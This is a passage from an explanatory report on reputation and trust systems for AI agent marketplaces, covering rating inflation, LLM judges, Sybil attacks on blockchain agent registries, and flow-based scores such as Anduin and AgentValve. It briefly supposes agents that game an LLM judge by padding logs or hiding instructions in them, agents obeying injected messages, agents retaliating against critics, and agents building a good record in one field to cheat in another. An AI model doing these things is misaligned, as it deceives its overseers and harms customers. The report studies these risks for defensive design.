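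Personal scores suit a customer with a long history and unusual needs, or one that has reason to distrust the other raters. A first-time buyer has no history and needs a global score. Global scores also protect small customers. If the accounting firm cheats the bakery, the bakery's complaint lowers the global score that every later customer sees. With personal scores, large companies that had never dealt with the bakery might ignore its complaint. The accounting firm can also check and dispute one public score more easily than thousands of private ones. A marketplace could reasonably publish a global score and let experienced buyers recalculate it from the ratings they trust.

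### One number or one for each skill

An agent's record of reconciling 500 invoices is weak evidence of whether it can write a contract. A single score for all kinds of work can even do harm, as a simulation in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* shows. The 100 agents worked in five fields, and each customer chose among eight candidates. Dishonest agents first earned good ratings for writing code, then moved to security reviews and did them badly.

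When customers chose at random, the attack succeeded 22% of the time. With one EigenTrust score covering all five fields, the rate rose to 38%, because attackers used their good reputations in coding to get work in security. In a separate test with only one field, EigenTrust had cut the success rate from 14% to 4%, so the algorithm itself did not cause the increase. Keeping a separate EigenTrust score for each field brought the rate back to 22%, the same as choosing at random.

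The designers' own method reached 3%. It lets reputation carry over between similar fields, marks down agents whose conduct varies from field to field, and takes a deposit from agents caught cheating. Since the method combines these measures, and the simulation assumes that proof of cheating is available, the result does not show which measure helped. The method also wrongly flagged 55% of the honest agents. The designers say it would need better thresholds, appeals and human oversight before anyone used it in practice.

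Splitting the record by skill leaves less evidence for each score. An agent with 200 flawless jobs has a beta score of 0.995, but if the jobs were spread evenly over ten skills, it would score only 0.95 in each. A designer could count work in a related skill at, say, a quarter of its normal weight. Bookkeeping jobs would then add a little to the payroll score and nothing to the contracts score.

### Inflated ratings and retaliation

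All these calculations depend on raters reporting bad jobs, and on human marketplaces they often don't. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's sample of 36,233 sales, 99.1% of buyers' comments about sellers were positive, 0.3% were neutral and 0.6% were negative. Most of the sales probably went well, but *Engineering cooperation*, by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, cites evidence that mildly dissatisfied traders are less likely to report their experience, perhaps because they are unsure who was at fault.

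Fear of retaliation is another reason for buyers to stay silent, since eBay sellers could rate buyers too at the time. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers left negative comments for 1.2% of buyers overall, but for 19.4% of the buyers who had criticised them. This doesn't prove retaliation, because a parcel lost in the post can leave both sides angry.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found stronger evidence in the timing of ratings from about 700,000 eBay transactions. The two ratings matched far more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). The order should matter little if both sides were simply reacting to the same problem, such as a lost parcel. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating was negative, but took about three days if it was positive. When both sides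 complained, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time.

Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies. In a *blind* system, neither side sees the other's rating before giving its own. The other remedy lets buyers leave an additional rating to which sellers can't respond. Either could leave a system with too many complaints instead of too few, because returning favours also encourages people to report satisfactory trades. eBay chose the additional rating. From May 2007, buyers could rate sellers anonymously on four criteria, and eBay published these ratings only as moving averages, so a seller could not tell which buyer had given it a low rating (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016).

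Sellers can retaliate for strategic reasons, not only out of hurt feelings. Bolton and colleagues point out that retaliation can deter future critics, who see it in the seller's history, and that it made buyers more likely to agree to withdraw both ratings. An operator could instruct an agent to retaliate, and the agent would then do so within seconds of every complaint. Agent marketplaces should therefore adopt one of these remedies from the start. One-sided ratings have little downside where buyers pay in advance, because those buyers have few ways to cheat, and a seller attacked by a buyer's agent can file an incident report.

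### Language models as raters

A large language model (LLM) can assess every job, including those that customers never rate, and it has no business of its own that a bad review could hurt. Recent tests compare such *LLM judges* with people who assess the same work.

The best results are for specific yes-or-no questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a human each made 941 decisions about work by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks, and they agreed on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.90. Two runs of GPT-5.5 disagreed with each other about as often as they did with the human. *iPrefBench* (2026) found similar agreement, 95.7%, for agents that operate phones.

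Agreement was lower in tests that asked for a broader verdict. *PAUSE* (2026) asked four models whether personal assistants had completed their tasks. The models agreed with people 80% to 87% of the time on easy tasks and 77% to 85% on hard ones. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the main judge matched human labels 89% of the time for an answer's quality, 83% for its faithfulness and 81% for its usefulness.

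These tests used different judges, so the kind of question may not explain the whole gap. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, because the same three models judged coding agents on several criteria. The models agreed strongly with people on narrow matters, such as whether an agent had tampered with its environment, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which meant tracking everything it did through a long log. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) similarly explains that agents that operate computers are hard to judge because a task can run to hundreds of steps, each dependent on those before it.

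LLM judges also have biases. When they compare two answers, the order and length of the answers can sway them. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes three more biases that are specific to agents. A judge may prefer the longer log even when the extra steps achieve nothing, overlook a call to a tool that does not exist, or miss a wrong value passed to a real tool, such as the payment amount in an invoice agent's call.

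Even 96% agreement is not enough to rank very reliable agents. Suppose a judge is wrong about 4% of good jobs and 4% of bad ones. If an agent fails 2% of its jobs, the judge will report failures in 5.8% of them, and two-thirds of those reports will be false. An agent that fails 1% will appear to fail 4.9%. Scoring more jobs won't correct this, because the score will converge on the wrong value. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which collected 931 logs with expert labels, warns that misjudging 10% to 15% of them can change agents' rankings substantially.

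A marketplace can correct for its judge's error rates if it knows them. To estimate them, it would need people to check a random sample of verdicts, with separate samples for short and long jobs, since a judge may do much worse on long ones. People make mistakes too, so agreement with them only approximates accuracy. Most of these tests also used ordinary work, whereas an agent trying to improve its reputation might write its log to impress the judge, or even hide instructions in it.

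LLM judges are therefore best suited to narrow checks on every job and to choosing which jobs a person should examine. Their verdicts alone should not get an agent expelled.

### What a buyer should see besides the score

The score should come with the number of jobs behind it, the range of plausible values, and the number of bad outcomes, which are easy to miss in a single figure. On eBay, a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints had a net score of 100, and a seller with 100 positives and three negatives had 97. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated that the chance of a problem was 0.18% with the first seller and 0.53% with the second, almost three times as high. Buyers had to scroll through all the praise to find the complaints.

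Serious incidents need an entry separate from the score. Suppose the accounting agent does 500 good jobs and then leaks a customer's bank details, and the marketplace counts the leak as 50 bad jobs. The agent's beta score will be 0.91, the same as that of an agent that delivered 45 of its 500 jobs late. A bakery might accept the late agent but refuse the one that leaked data. It can tell them apart only if the listing describes the incident and what the operator did about it.

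Buyers should also see how large the past jobs were. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales.

A useful listing for the accounting agent might give a score of 0.90 for reconciling invoices, with 180 good jobs out of 200 and a range of 85% to 93%. It could add that customers rated 140 of the jobs, a human bookkeeper checked 20, and a language model alone judged the other 40. It would also give the results for the past month, the date of the last model change and the value of the largest job, and say that the agent had never done payroll. A person may read only the first line, but a buying agent can use all the figures to calculate its own score for the job at hand.

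## Fake identities and bought ratings

The accounting agent's listing shows that customers rated 140 of its jobs. If the firm that runs the agent also controls 100 of those customers, buyers can't trust the score, however carefully the marketplace calculates it.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research explained why a marketplace that knows its members only through their messages can't determine which accounts are fake by examining them more closely. One computer can send messages under a hundred names, and the messages need not contain any sign that the names belong together.

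The marketplace could demand something scarce from each account, such as the solution to a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. But someone with the power of 100 ordinary computers can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and pass as 100 members. The marketplace also has to test all the accounts at once, or one computer can take the test repeatedly under different names. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones fails too, because an attacker with enough accepted fake accounts can use them to vouch for more.

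Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. Identity binding relies on such an authority. Fees, puzzles and stakes limit how many fake identities an attacker can create by requiring money or computation for each one, but they don't rule out fakes.

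### Why averages fail

Suppose five customers each give an agent 60 out of 100. Its operator then opens 20 accounts and uses each one to give the agent 100. The average rises from 60 to (5 × 60 + 20 × 100)/25 = 92.

The beta score resists fake ratings no better. An agent with three good jobs out of five scores 0.57, and 20 invented good jobs raise that to 0.89. The invented jobs also narrow the range of plausible values, so the false score looks more reliable than the honest one. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but here the operator controls 20 of the 25 ratings, so the median is 100.

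A long honest record increases the number of fake ratings needed to raise an agent's average, but doesn't prevent the attack. If an agent has n ratings that average m, raising the average to a target T takes n(T − m)/(100 − T) fake ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with five ratings of 60 needs 15 fakes to reach 90, and one with 500 ratings of 60 needs 1,500. Whether that protects anyone depends on how much a fake rating costs.

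### Ratings on a public blockchain

The most detailed evidence on that cost comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can secretly alter it. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and can link it to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry stores clients' feedback as a number, with optional labels for what it measures. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

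The registries publish feedback and leave others to judge it. A version of the standard published by Ethereum warns that ratings are open to Sybil attacks unless users filter them by reviewer, and it predicts that other companies will build systems to rate reviewers. In that version, an agent has to sign a permission before a client can rate it. This would stop some spam, but an operator could sign permissions for its own fake clients and withhold them from real clients who are unhappy.

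The registry now in use doesn't require raters to show that they ever hired the agent, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* It bars only the agent's owner and authorised operator from rating it, and the owner can get round this by opening another wallet (a blockchain account).

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three chains. The table gives their main figures.

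| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
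| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the registered agents seem to be operating. The study's percentages count every service that an agent's file declares, whether or not anything responds at the address, although the abstract calls these services "live". On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. A total of 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC, shared one stock description of a trading agent with "on-chain reputation".

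An empty registration isn't necessarily fake, since people may reserve an identity before they use it. Platforms also register identities in bulk for their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

The feedback is hard to interpret even when it is honest, because reviewers used the rating number for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even among ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so the middle half of those ratings ran from 4 to 86.

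The registry also accepts extremely large ratings, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, an attacker would need more ratings, but usually not many more. Among ratings that appeared to use that scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

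At the median costs in the table, the 20 fake ratings in the earlier example would cost $1.10 on Ethereum, about 8 cents on BSC and about 5 cents on Base, plus small fees for funding the wallets. Agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating there. This figure is an agent's whole income rather than an attacker's gain from fake ratings, but even a tiny gain would cover the cost.

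At least 98.7% of feedback records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type x402 uses. The others may have used a free service or paid some other way, but a customer reading their ratings can't tell whether they did.

### How far to trust the Sybil count

Someone has to send a new wallet some of the blockchain's currency before it can pay fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each reviewer, then who first sent money to that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same source and flagged them as Sybils. They also linked wallets across blockchains if the same address had funded them.

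Some of these groups behaved as fake reviewers would. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder gave 90 ratings to only three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, and each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the 80 then gave no more ratings.

But the rule can also flag people who have no connection to each other. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay out thousands of customers' withdrawals from a single wallet, so two people who bought their first coins there would have the same first funder. The study excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) but mentions no exclusion for exchanges. It also didn't test the rule on reviewers already known to be honest or fake, so the rule's error rate is unknown.

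The rule also misses some fakes. The operator of the 80 wallets on Base funded them through a smart contract, so the exclusion removes the link between them. Anyone who knows the rule can evade it by funding each wallet from a different source.

Payment records give further reason for doubt. On Base, 770 ratings declared a proof of payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%. It flagged the same share of ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues infer that declaring a proof is no sign of honesty, because the registry doesn't check it. Yet 668 of the 770 ratings include the code of a real payment into one marketplace's escrow account. At least 611 of those were flagged, since the rule left only 57 of the 770 unflagged. Some operators may have paid themselves or copied the codes from other people's payments. Or real customers may have written the ratings, using wallets that one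 company had funded.

Coordinated ratings aren't always bought praise. Among agents that also had other feedback, flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by about 9 points on BSC, and made almost no difference on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base rated 11,618 agents that had no link to a description file, and few people would pay to promote an agent that customers can't find. Many of the labels on Base concerned risk, so part of this feedback may come from automated services that assess every agent on the list.

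The BSC figures depend on very few people or programs. There were only 76 reviewers, and one group of 20 wrote about three-quarters of the feedback.

A small number of parties probably produced most of the feedback on BSC and Base, for reasons that aren't always clear. The exact percentages of Sybils are much less certain because they depend on the detection rule. Under any rule, a rating costs little and evidence of jobs is missing, which is reason enough not to choose an agent by its average score in these registries.

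### Repairs to the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to both registries. One standard test should separate working agents from reserved names, and search tools should hide the reserved names. Each label should have a fixed unit and range, so that nobody averages dollars with scores out of five. A median or trimmed average should replace the plain average, and the registry should limit how much any reviewer can contribute; one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

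These changes would stop the crudest attacks, but not an operator who uses 20 wallets to outvote five honest ratings. To prevent that, the study recommends tying each rating to a payment or task the system can verify, and making influence more expensive as the money at risk grows, for example by requiring a stake. It also recommends grouping reviewers by funding source or verified identity and capping each group's contribution.

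Grouping by funding source would have the same weaknesses as the detection rule. Verified payments are a better filter, although operators can still pay themselves. The study leaves building and testing the changes to others.

### Scores with a starting point

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a more basic limit: no useful symmetric score can be immune to Sybil attacks. A score is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats no participant as special. Averages and customer counts are both symmetric.

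An attacker can copy the entire network with fake accounts, creating a fake agent for every real agent and a fake rating for every real rating. The fake counterpart of the best agent then has exactly the same pattern of ratings as the best agent, and because a symmetric score depends only on that pattern, it must be the same for both.

This result need not apply to a score calculated from a specific party's position in the network, such as that of the customer or someone the designers trust. The attacker gains nothing from the copied network if no trust leads from that party into it.

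EigenTrust starts from pre-trusted parties. In the earlier example, the pre-trusted agent P had a score of 0.56, and A and B had 0.22 each. Suppose an attacker persuades or pays A to give a tenth of its trust to a cluster of fakes, which trust only one another. Each round, the cluster receives 0.8 × 0.1 of A's score and keeps 0.8 of its own, so

cluster's score = 0.08 × A's score + 0.8 × cluster's score

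This makes the cluster's score 0.4 times A's. Solving the other equations again gives P a score of 0.51, A and B 0.20 each, and the cluster 0.08 in total, regardless of how many fakes it contains.

The limit depends on how much trust returns to P in each round. If 5% returns instead of 20%, trust that enters the cluster circulates there for longer, and the cluster gets 0.32, almost twice A's score of 0.17.

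Another weakness of EigenTrust is that an agent can raise its score by creating a fake identity, even if no other real agent trusts it more. Suppose A stops trusting P and gives all its trust to one fake, which gives all its trust back to A. A's score rises from 0.22 to 0.33, overtaking P's, which falls to 0.29.

### Maximum flow

Cheng and Friedman also described network-flow scores that don't have this weakness. In a *max-flow* score, each link has a capacity equal to how much one party trusts another. An agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the customer along all paths combined without exceeding any link's capacity.

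Suppose the bakery trusts a payroll agent with $30 and a tax agent with $20. The payroll agent trusts an invoice agent with $10, and the tax agent trusts the same invoice agent with $25. The bakery can send $10 of trust through the payroll agent and $20 through the tax agent, so the invoice agent scores $30.

Suppose the invoice agent is dishonest and creates 1,000 fake identities, each of which trusts it and the other fakes with a million dollars. Its score remains $30, because every path from the bakery still passes through the payroll agent or the tax agent. It can raise its score only by getting a real party to trust it with more money.

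But the limit applies to each score separately. If the invoice agent trusts each of its fakes with $30, the bakery will see 1,000 more agents that score $30. A bakery that risked $30 on each could lose $30,000. A max-flow score stops an agent from raising its own score with fakes, but a marketplace that uses one still has to prevent the fakes from getting good scores through the agent's trust in them.

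### Anduin

Customers seldom declare how many dollars they would trust each supplier with, so Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, use past payments to measure the links between them. They did the work at Circle, the company behind USDC, the main currency for x402 payments. Circle therefore stands to gain if agent markets adopt a rating system built on those payments.

The data cover about 66 million x402 payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

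Anduin looks for other customers of the providers a buyer already uses, then for other providers those customers pay. Suppose the bakery has paid a translation agent $4. Another customer of the translation agent has paid it $8 and a design agent $8. A third customer has paid each agent $1. The design agent's max-flow score for the bakery is $4, because all the trust has to pass through the bakery's $4 link to the translation agent.

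This version produced tied top scores for most buyers and predicted their choices poorly. The version that Ramji and colleagues prefer multiplies the bakery's link by the number of customers who connect the two agents. There are two such customers, so the link can carry $8, and the design agent's score rises to $8.

An attacker who wants a high score for a fraudulent provider needs fake customers that also pay the providers the buyer uses. When a fake customer pays the fraudulent provider, the attacker keeps the money, minus fees, but it loses whatever the fake pays to honest providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fraudulent provider's score can't exceed what the attacker has paid to honest providers, no matter how many fakes it creates.

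The test of Anduin covered 813 buyers, all those who bought from an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after a cutoff date. Using only earlier payments, the preferred version put the provider that the buyer went on to choose at the top of the list in 22.8% of cases, with an average of 381 candidates per list. Counting the customers in common did just as well, at 23.2%. But putting a fraudulent provider at the top of all 813 lists would have cost $8,259 under Anduin, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under the simple count.

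The 20% applies to the most ambitious attack. Getting into the top five on every list would have cost $1,661, or 4% of the buyers' spending. An attacker targeting only the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, could have reached the top of that buyer's list for $291. The payments would also have bought services that the attacker might have had a use for.

The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't own any provider the buyer already uses, which is a strong assumption in a market where anybody can sell a cheap, good service as bait. Suppose the bakery has spent $1 on such a service. The attacker can have 100 fakes each pay $1 to the bait and $1 to the fraudulent provider, and gets all the money back except the fees. Under the preferred formula, the fraudulent provider then scores $100. At the fee of 1.7 cents per payment that Ramji and colleagues assume, the 200 payments cost the attacker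 $3.40. The plain max-flow version would limit the score to $1, but its predictions were much worse.

A payment doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied, so Anduin measures only the business a seller gets. The test also checked only whom buyers chose next, not whether they were satisfied with that choice.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses max-flow for a different purpose, to limit how much money buyers can lose. A payment goes ahead only if the paths of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity to cover it. The researchers are from Purdue University, Google and the blockchain company Mysten Labs.

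The payment then reserves that capacity, so nobody else can use it until the buyer gives feedback or the deadline passes. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the size of the payment. Neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, frees the capacity without changing that trust, while a complaint destroys the capacity.

Reservation solves the problem of the 1,000 fakes with $30 each. The first $30 payment to any of them would use up all the capacity leading to the group, and the system would refuse the next. In general, honest agents' unresolved payments to an attacker's group can't exceed the total capacity of their links to it. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, adding up to 10,000 fakes didn't raise this limit. The two rival policies in the test were easy to beat because they let the amount at risk grow with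 every fake, but the limit itself follows from the arithmetic of the network.

The limit covers only what is at risk at any one moment. If the bakery doesn't discover the wrongly matched invoices until its tax return is due, the feedback deadline will have passed, and the crooked agent can use the same capacity to cheat someone else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A longer deadline would catch more fraud but also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

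Buyers can also abuse the system by paying honest agents and then complaining to destroy trust between those agents. If paths are limited to six links, an attacker can destroy at most $5 of honest capacity for every $1 it has paid to honest agents. The attacker may still get good work for that dollar, or even a refund.

The cost of the check is a practical obstacle. At recent Ethereum prices, approving the simplest kind of payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, while the median payment in the Anduin data was one cent. The check makes more sense for large jobs or on a cheaper blockchain.

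Douceur's argument also applies to AgentValve. All trust in AgentValve starts with a few agents called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest. Somebody has to choose these agents, as with EigenTrust's pre-trusted parties.

### What honest newcomers pay

Flow-based scores keep out fakes because no established party trusts them yet. The same is true of an honest agent on its first day.

Under Anduin, a new provider has no score for a buyer until one of that buyer's fellow customers tries it. The test on 813 buyers left out providers with fewer than two customers, so it doesn't show how long a good newcomer would have to wait. New buyers have a milder version of the problem, because they see no scores until they make a purchase. Ramji and colleagues suggest that they start from a list of vetted providers.

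In AgentValve, a new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee, and a TrustRoot extends it the same amount of trust. A new bookkeeping agent would have to pay $50 before it could take its first $50 job. It could reuse that trust after each satisfied customer, so the fee might be small when spread over many jobs. A cheat pays the same fee, so it only breaks even if its first victim complains in time. The fee is hardest on honest sellers who are short of money or want to do only a few jobs.

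Too little trust may reach even established agents. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. Every pair was connected by a path, but 44 of the payments exceeded the combined capacity of all the paths between the two agents. With at most four paths of six links each, the system would have approved only 41 of the 100. Approval rates were much higher in denser artificial networks, so this problem may ease as a market grows. But an open market also needs protection from fake identities while it is small.

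A marketplace operator can admit newcomers more easily by verifying who runs a new agent, giving it a few test jobs, and limiting the size of its early work. The operator can also accept ratings only from customers who paid, and count all of a verified customer's accounts as one rater. Flow-based scores are most useful where no one can do these things, or where customers don't trust the party that does them.

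## When the threat of a bad reputation deters misconduct

A reputation system can help customers choose an agent without giving the people behind the agent a reason to behave. If an accounting agent mismatches one invoice in fifty, a bakery can learn this from the agent's ratings even if nobody behind the agent cares about them. To deter misconduct, the system also has to make somebody lose more from the misconduct than it brings in, which is hard when a new name costs almost nothing.

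### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation is possible among strangers who can change their names for free. In their model, participants meet in random pairs each round and decide whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After every round, a fixed share of the participants leave and newcomers replace them.

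With permanent names, participants can keep each other honest by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheater escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The participants could instead agree that everyone will stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter cheating, but a single typing error or one malicious participant would end all cooperation.

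The alternative is to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Established participants sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. If a tenth of the participants leave after each round, established participants have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers for this to deter cheating. A cheat who starts again then loses an average of 1.11 in the next round. He has a 90% chance of still being there, so his expected loss is 1, which cancels the extra 1 he gained by cheating.

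Dues waste some of the benefits of cooperation. A newcomer who pays dues loses 2 compared with honest dealing, while the established participant gains only 1. If a share α of the participants leave each round, the waste is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, or 5% when a tenth leave and 11% when a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can waste much less. The waste could be high in agent markets if operators often start and retire agents.

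On real marketplaces, dues take milder forms, such as the lower price that a new eBay seller has to accept. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, dues are better when they benefit somebody. A new agent's discount benefits its customers, whereas a rule that limits newcomers to small jobs prevents useful work without compensating anyone. The rule may still be worthwhile because it limits what a dishonest newcomer can steal.

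An entry fee makes the dues explicit and wastes nothing as long as someone receives the money, but it is a greater burden on poor people than on wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor participants as to wealthy ones, and everyone can expect to gain 10 from a lifetime of honest dealing. Deterring wealthy cheats would take a fee of at least about 110, but any fee above 10 would drive the poor participants away. Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once, much like the per-service codes that some personhood credentials provide.

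### Why a better record can raise the temptation

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every meeting offers the same gain from cheating, but in a real market an agent can steal more from a larger job. Gatta and colleagues' model allows for this by making the amount an agent can steal depend on its reputation.

The record in this model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The *level*, F, measures how good the agent's ratings are, and the *maturity*, M, measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine demand, v(F, M), the amount of business customers entrust to the agent. Gatta and colleagues set v equal to √(F × M) in their numerical examples, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the business it would get with a maturity of 1.

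In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee, f, on each dollar of business and decides how much effort to make. Effort costs money now but improves the agent's ratings later. If it cheats, it takes a share, θ, of the money customers have entrusted to it. It then forfeits its stake, pays a reset cost to get back into business, and starts again with a poor record. A discount factor, β, gives the present value of a dollar earned in the next period. If s is the stake per dollar of business and k is the reset cost, cheating pays when

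(θ − s)v − k + β × (value of starting again) > fv − cost of tying up the stake − cost of effort + β × (value of the record after honest work)

A better record increases v, so the agent has more to steal today, but it also increases the future income it would lose. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, the outcome depends on whether θ is larger than f/(1 − β), the present value of earning the fee forever.

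In most of the numerical examples, the fee is 6 cents per dollar of business and a cheat can take 70 cents. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20 in total, and a better record makes cheating less attractive. If β is 0.9, they are worth only 60 cents, and a better record makes cheating more attractive. In that case, a marketplace that gives its largest jobs to the agents with the best records could be choosing those with the most to gain by disappearing. Gatta and colleagues chose these figures for illustration and did not measure them in a real market.

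Cheating is also more attractive if an agent keeps part of its good reputation afterwards. For example, a single failure barely lowers the beta score of an agent with hundreds of good jobs. Gatta and colleagues calculated that forcing cheats to start again from almost nothing generally reduced the number of situations in which cheating was worthwhile. A marketplace that confirms an agent committed fraud should therefore penalize it more heavily than it would for an ordinary bad job.

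### How much an agent has to lose

In plain terms, honesty pays when

gain from cheating < lost future income + reset cost + stake

Suppose an agent earns $10 a week after expenses, with a weekly discount factor of 0.99. If its operator cheats and takes a new name, the agent earns nothing for ten weeks and then $10 a week again. The lost income is worth 10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹), or about $96. If a customer entrusts the agent with $300, losing that income is not enough to deter cheating. The reset cost, a stake or both would have to add about $204 to the operator's loss.

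| Weeks without income after a reset | Value of lost income | Further amount needed at risk for $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $290 |
| 10 | $96 | $204 |
| 26 | $230 | $70 |
| 36 | $304 | none |
| Forever | $1,000 | none |

The last row applies if the operator can never return. Whitewashing reduces the loss from $1,000 to $96 in this example, and cheap fake ratings could reduce the loss further by shortening the ten weeks. If the marketplace tied the agent to a verified company and could keep that company out, it would not need a stake for a $300 job.

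This is a simplification, because income usually recovers gradually and customers don't catch every cheat. If the operator had only a 50% chance of getting caught, and would otherwise keep its record, the total at risk would have to be $600 to deter cheating, which is $504 on top of the lost income.

The calculation also covers only one customer. An agent with a fixed stake of $204 could take $300 from each of two customers at once and lose only $300 in total. The stake therefore has to grow with the money the agent holds at any one time, as it does in Gatta and colleagues' model.

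An operator that plans to close next week has no future income to lose, so the marketplace would need to hold a stake covering the full $300 until customers had checked the last jobs. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis (2000) in which being able to privately sell a good name keeps its owner honest to the end. But such a sale also gives the buyer a record it didn't earn, as with the accounting firm's 41 agents.

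### What a stake costs

Somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees because a fee doesn't require a central authority to judge misconduct, and internet users often distrusted such authorities. The advantage of a stake is that an honest operator eventually gets it back.

Until then, the operator can't use the money for anything else. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a $204 stake costs about $10 a year, which an agent that earns $520 a year can easily afford. If the agent held $3,000 at a time and still earned $10 a week, it would need a stake of about $2,904, which would cost $145 a year at 5%. An operator that had to borrow at 20% would pay $581 a year, more than the agent earns, and would lose money by working honestly. Gatta and colleagues exclude stakes this expensive from their analysis, but warn that such stakes could make honesty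 less attractive than cheating.

Raising even a smaller stake may make cheating more tempting to a busy agent if keeping a dollar on deposit forever would cost more than a dollar in present value, because cheating ends the expense. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the deposit would have to cost more than 1% a week, far above ordinary interest rates. In the special case that Gatta and colleagues could solve exactly, the effect never made an honest agent cheat.

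A stake may also make honest agents less careful. Gatta and colleagues prove that among agents that never cheat, a larger stake never increases effort and can reduce it. The stake makes each extra job less profitable, so an agent has less reason to earn the good ratings that would bring in more jobs. Bookkeeping agents, for example, could match invoices carelessly even though they don't steal.

Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. The marketplace could also pay interest on the stake or accept assets that have few other uses. No one has yet tested these predictions in an agent market, and the model leaves out mistaken complaints, which could cost an honest operator its stake.

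### Whose incentive it is

Gatta and colleagues treat the agent and whoever controls it as a single decision-maker. In practice, the operator usually collects the income and puts up the stake, while the agent does the work. An agent instance that ends with its current job has no later income to protect, and it may not have access to its ratings.

Deterrence therefore works mainly through the operator. It can deter a firm from planning a theft and give it a reason to test new models, limit its agents' permissions and monitor their work. But it can't stop an agent that has already misread an instruction or obeyed an injected message. The penalty might lead the operator to repair the agent, but only after the first customer has suffered the loss.

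An operator can also tell its agent to protect its reputation, and language models may respond to a public record even without that instruction. Several recent experiments have tested how they respond.

### Experiments with language-model agents

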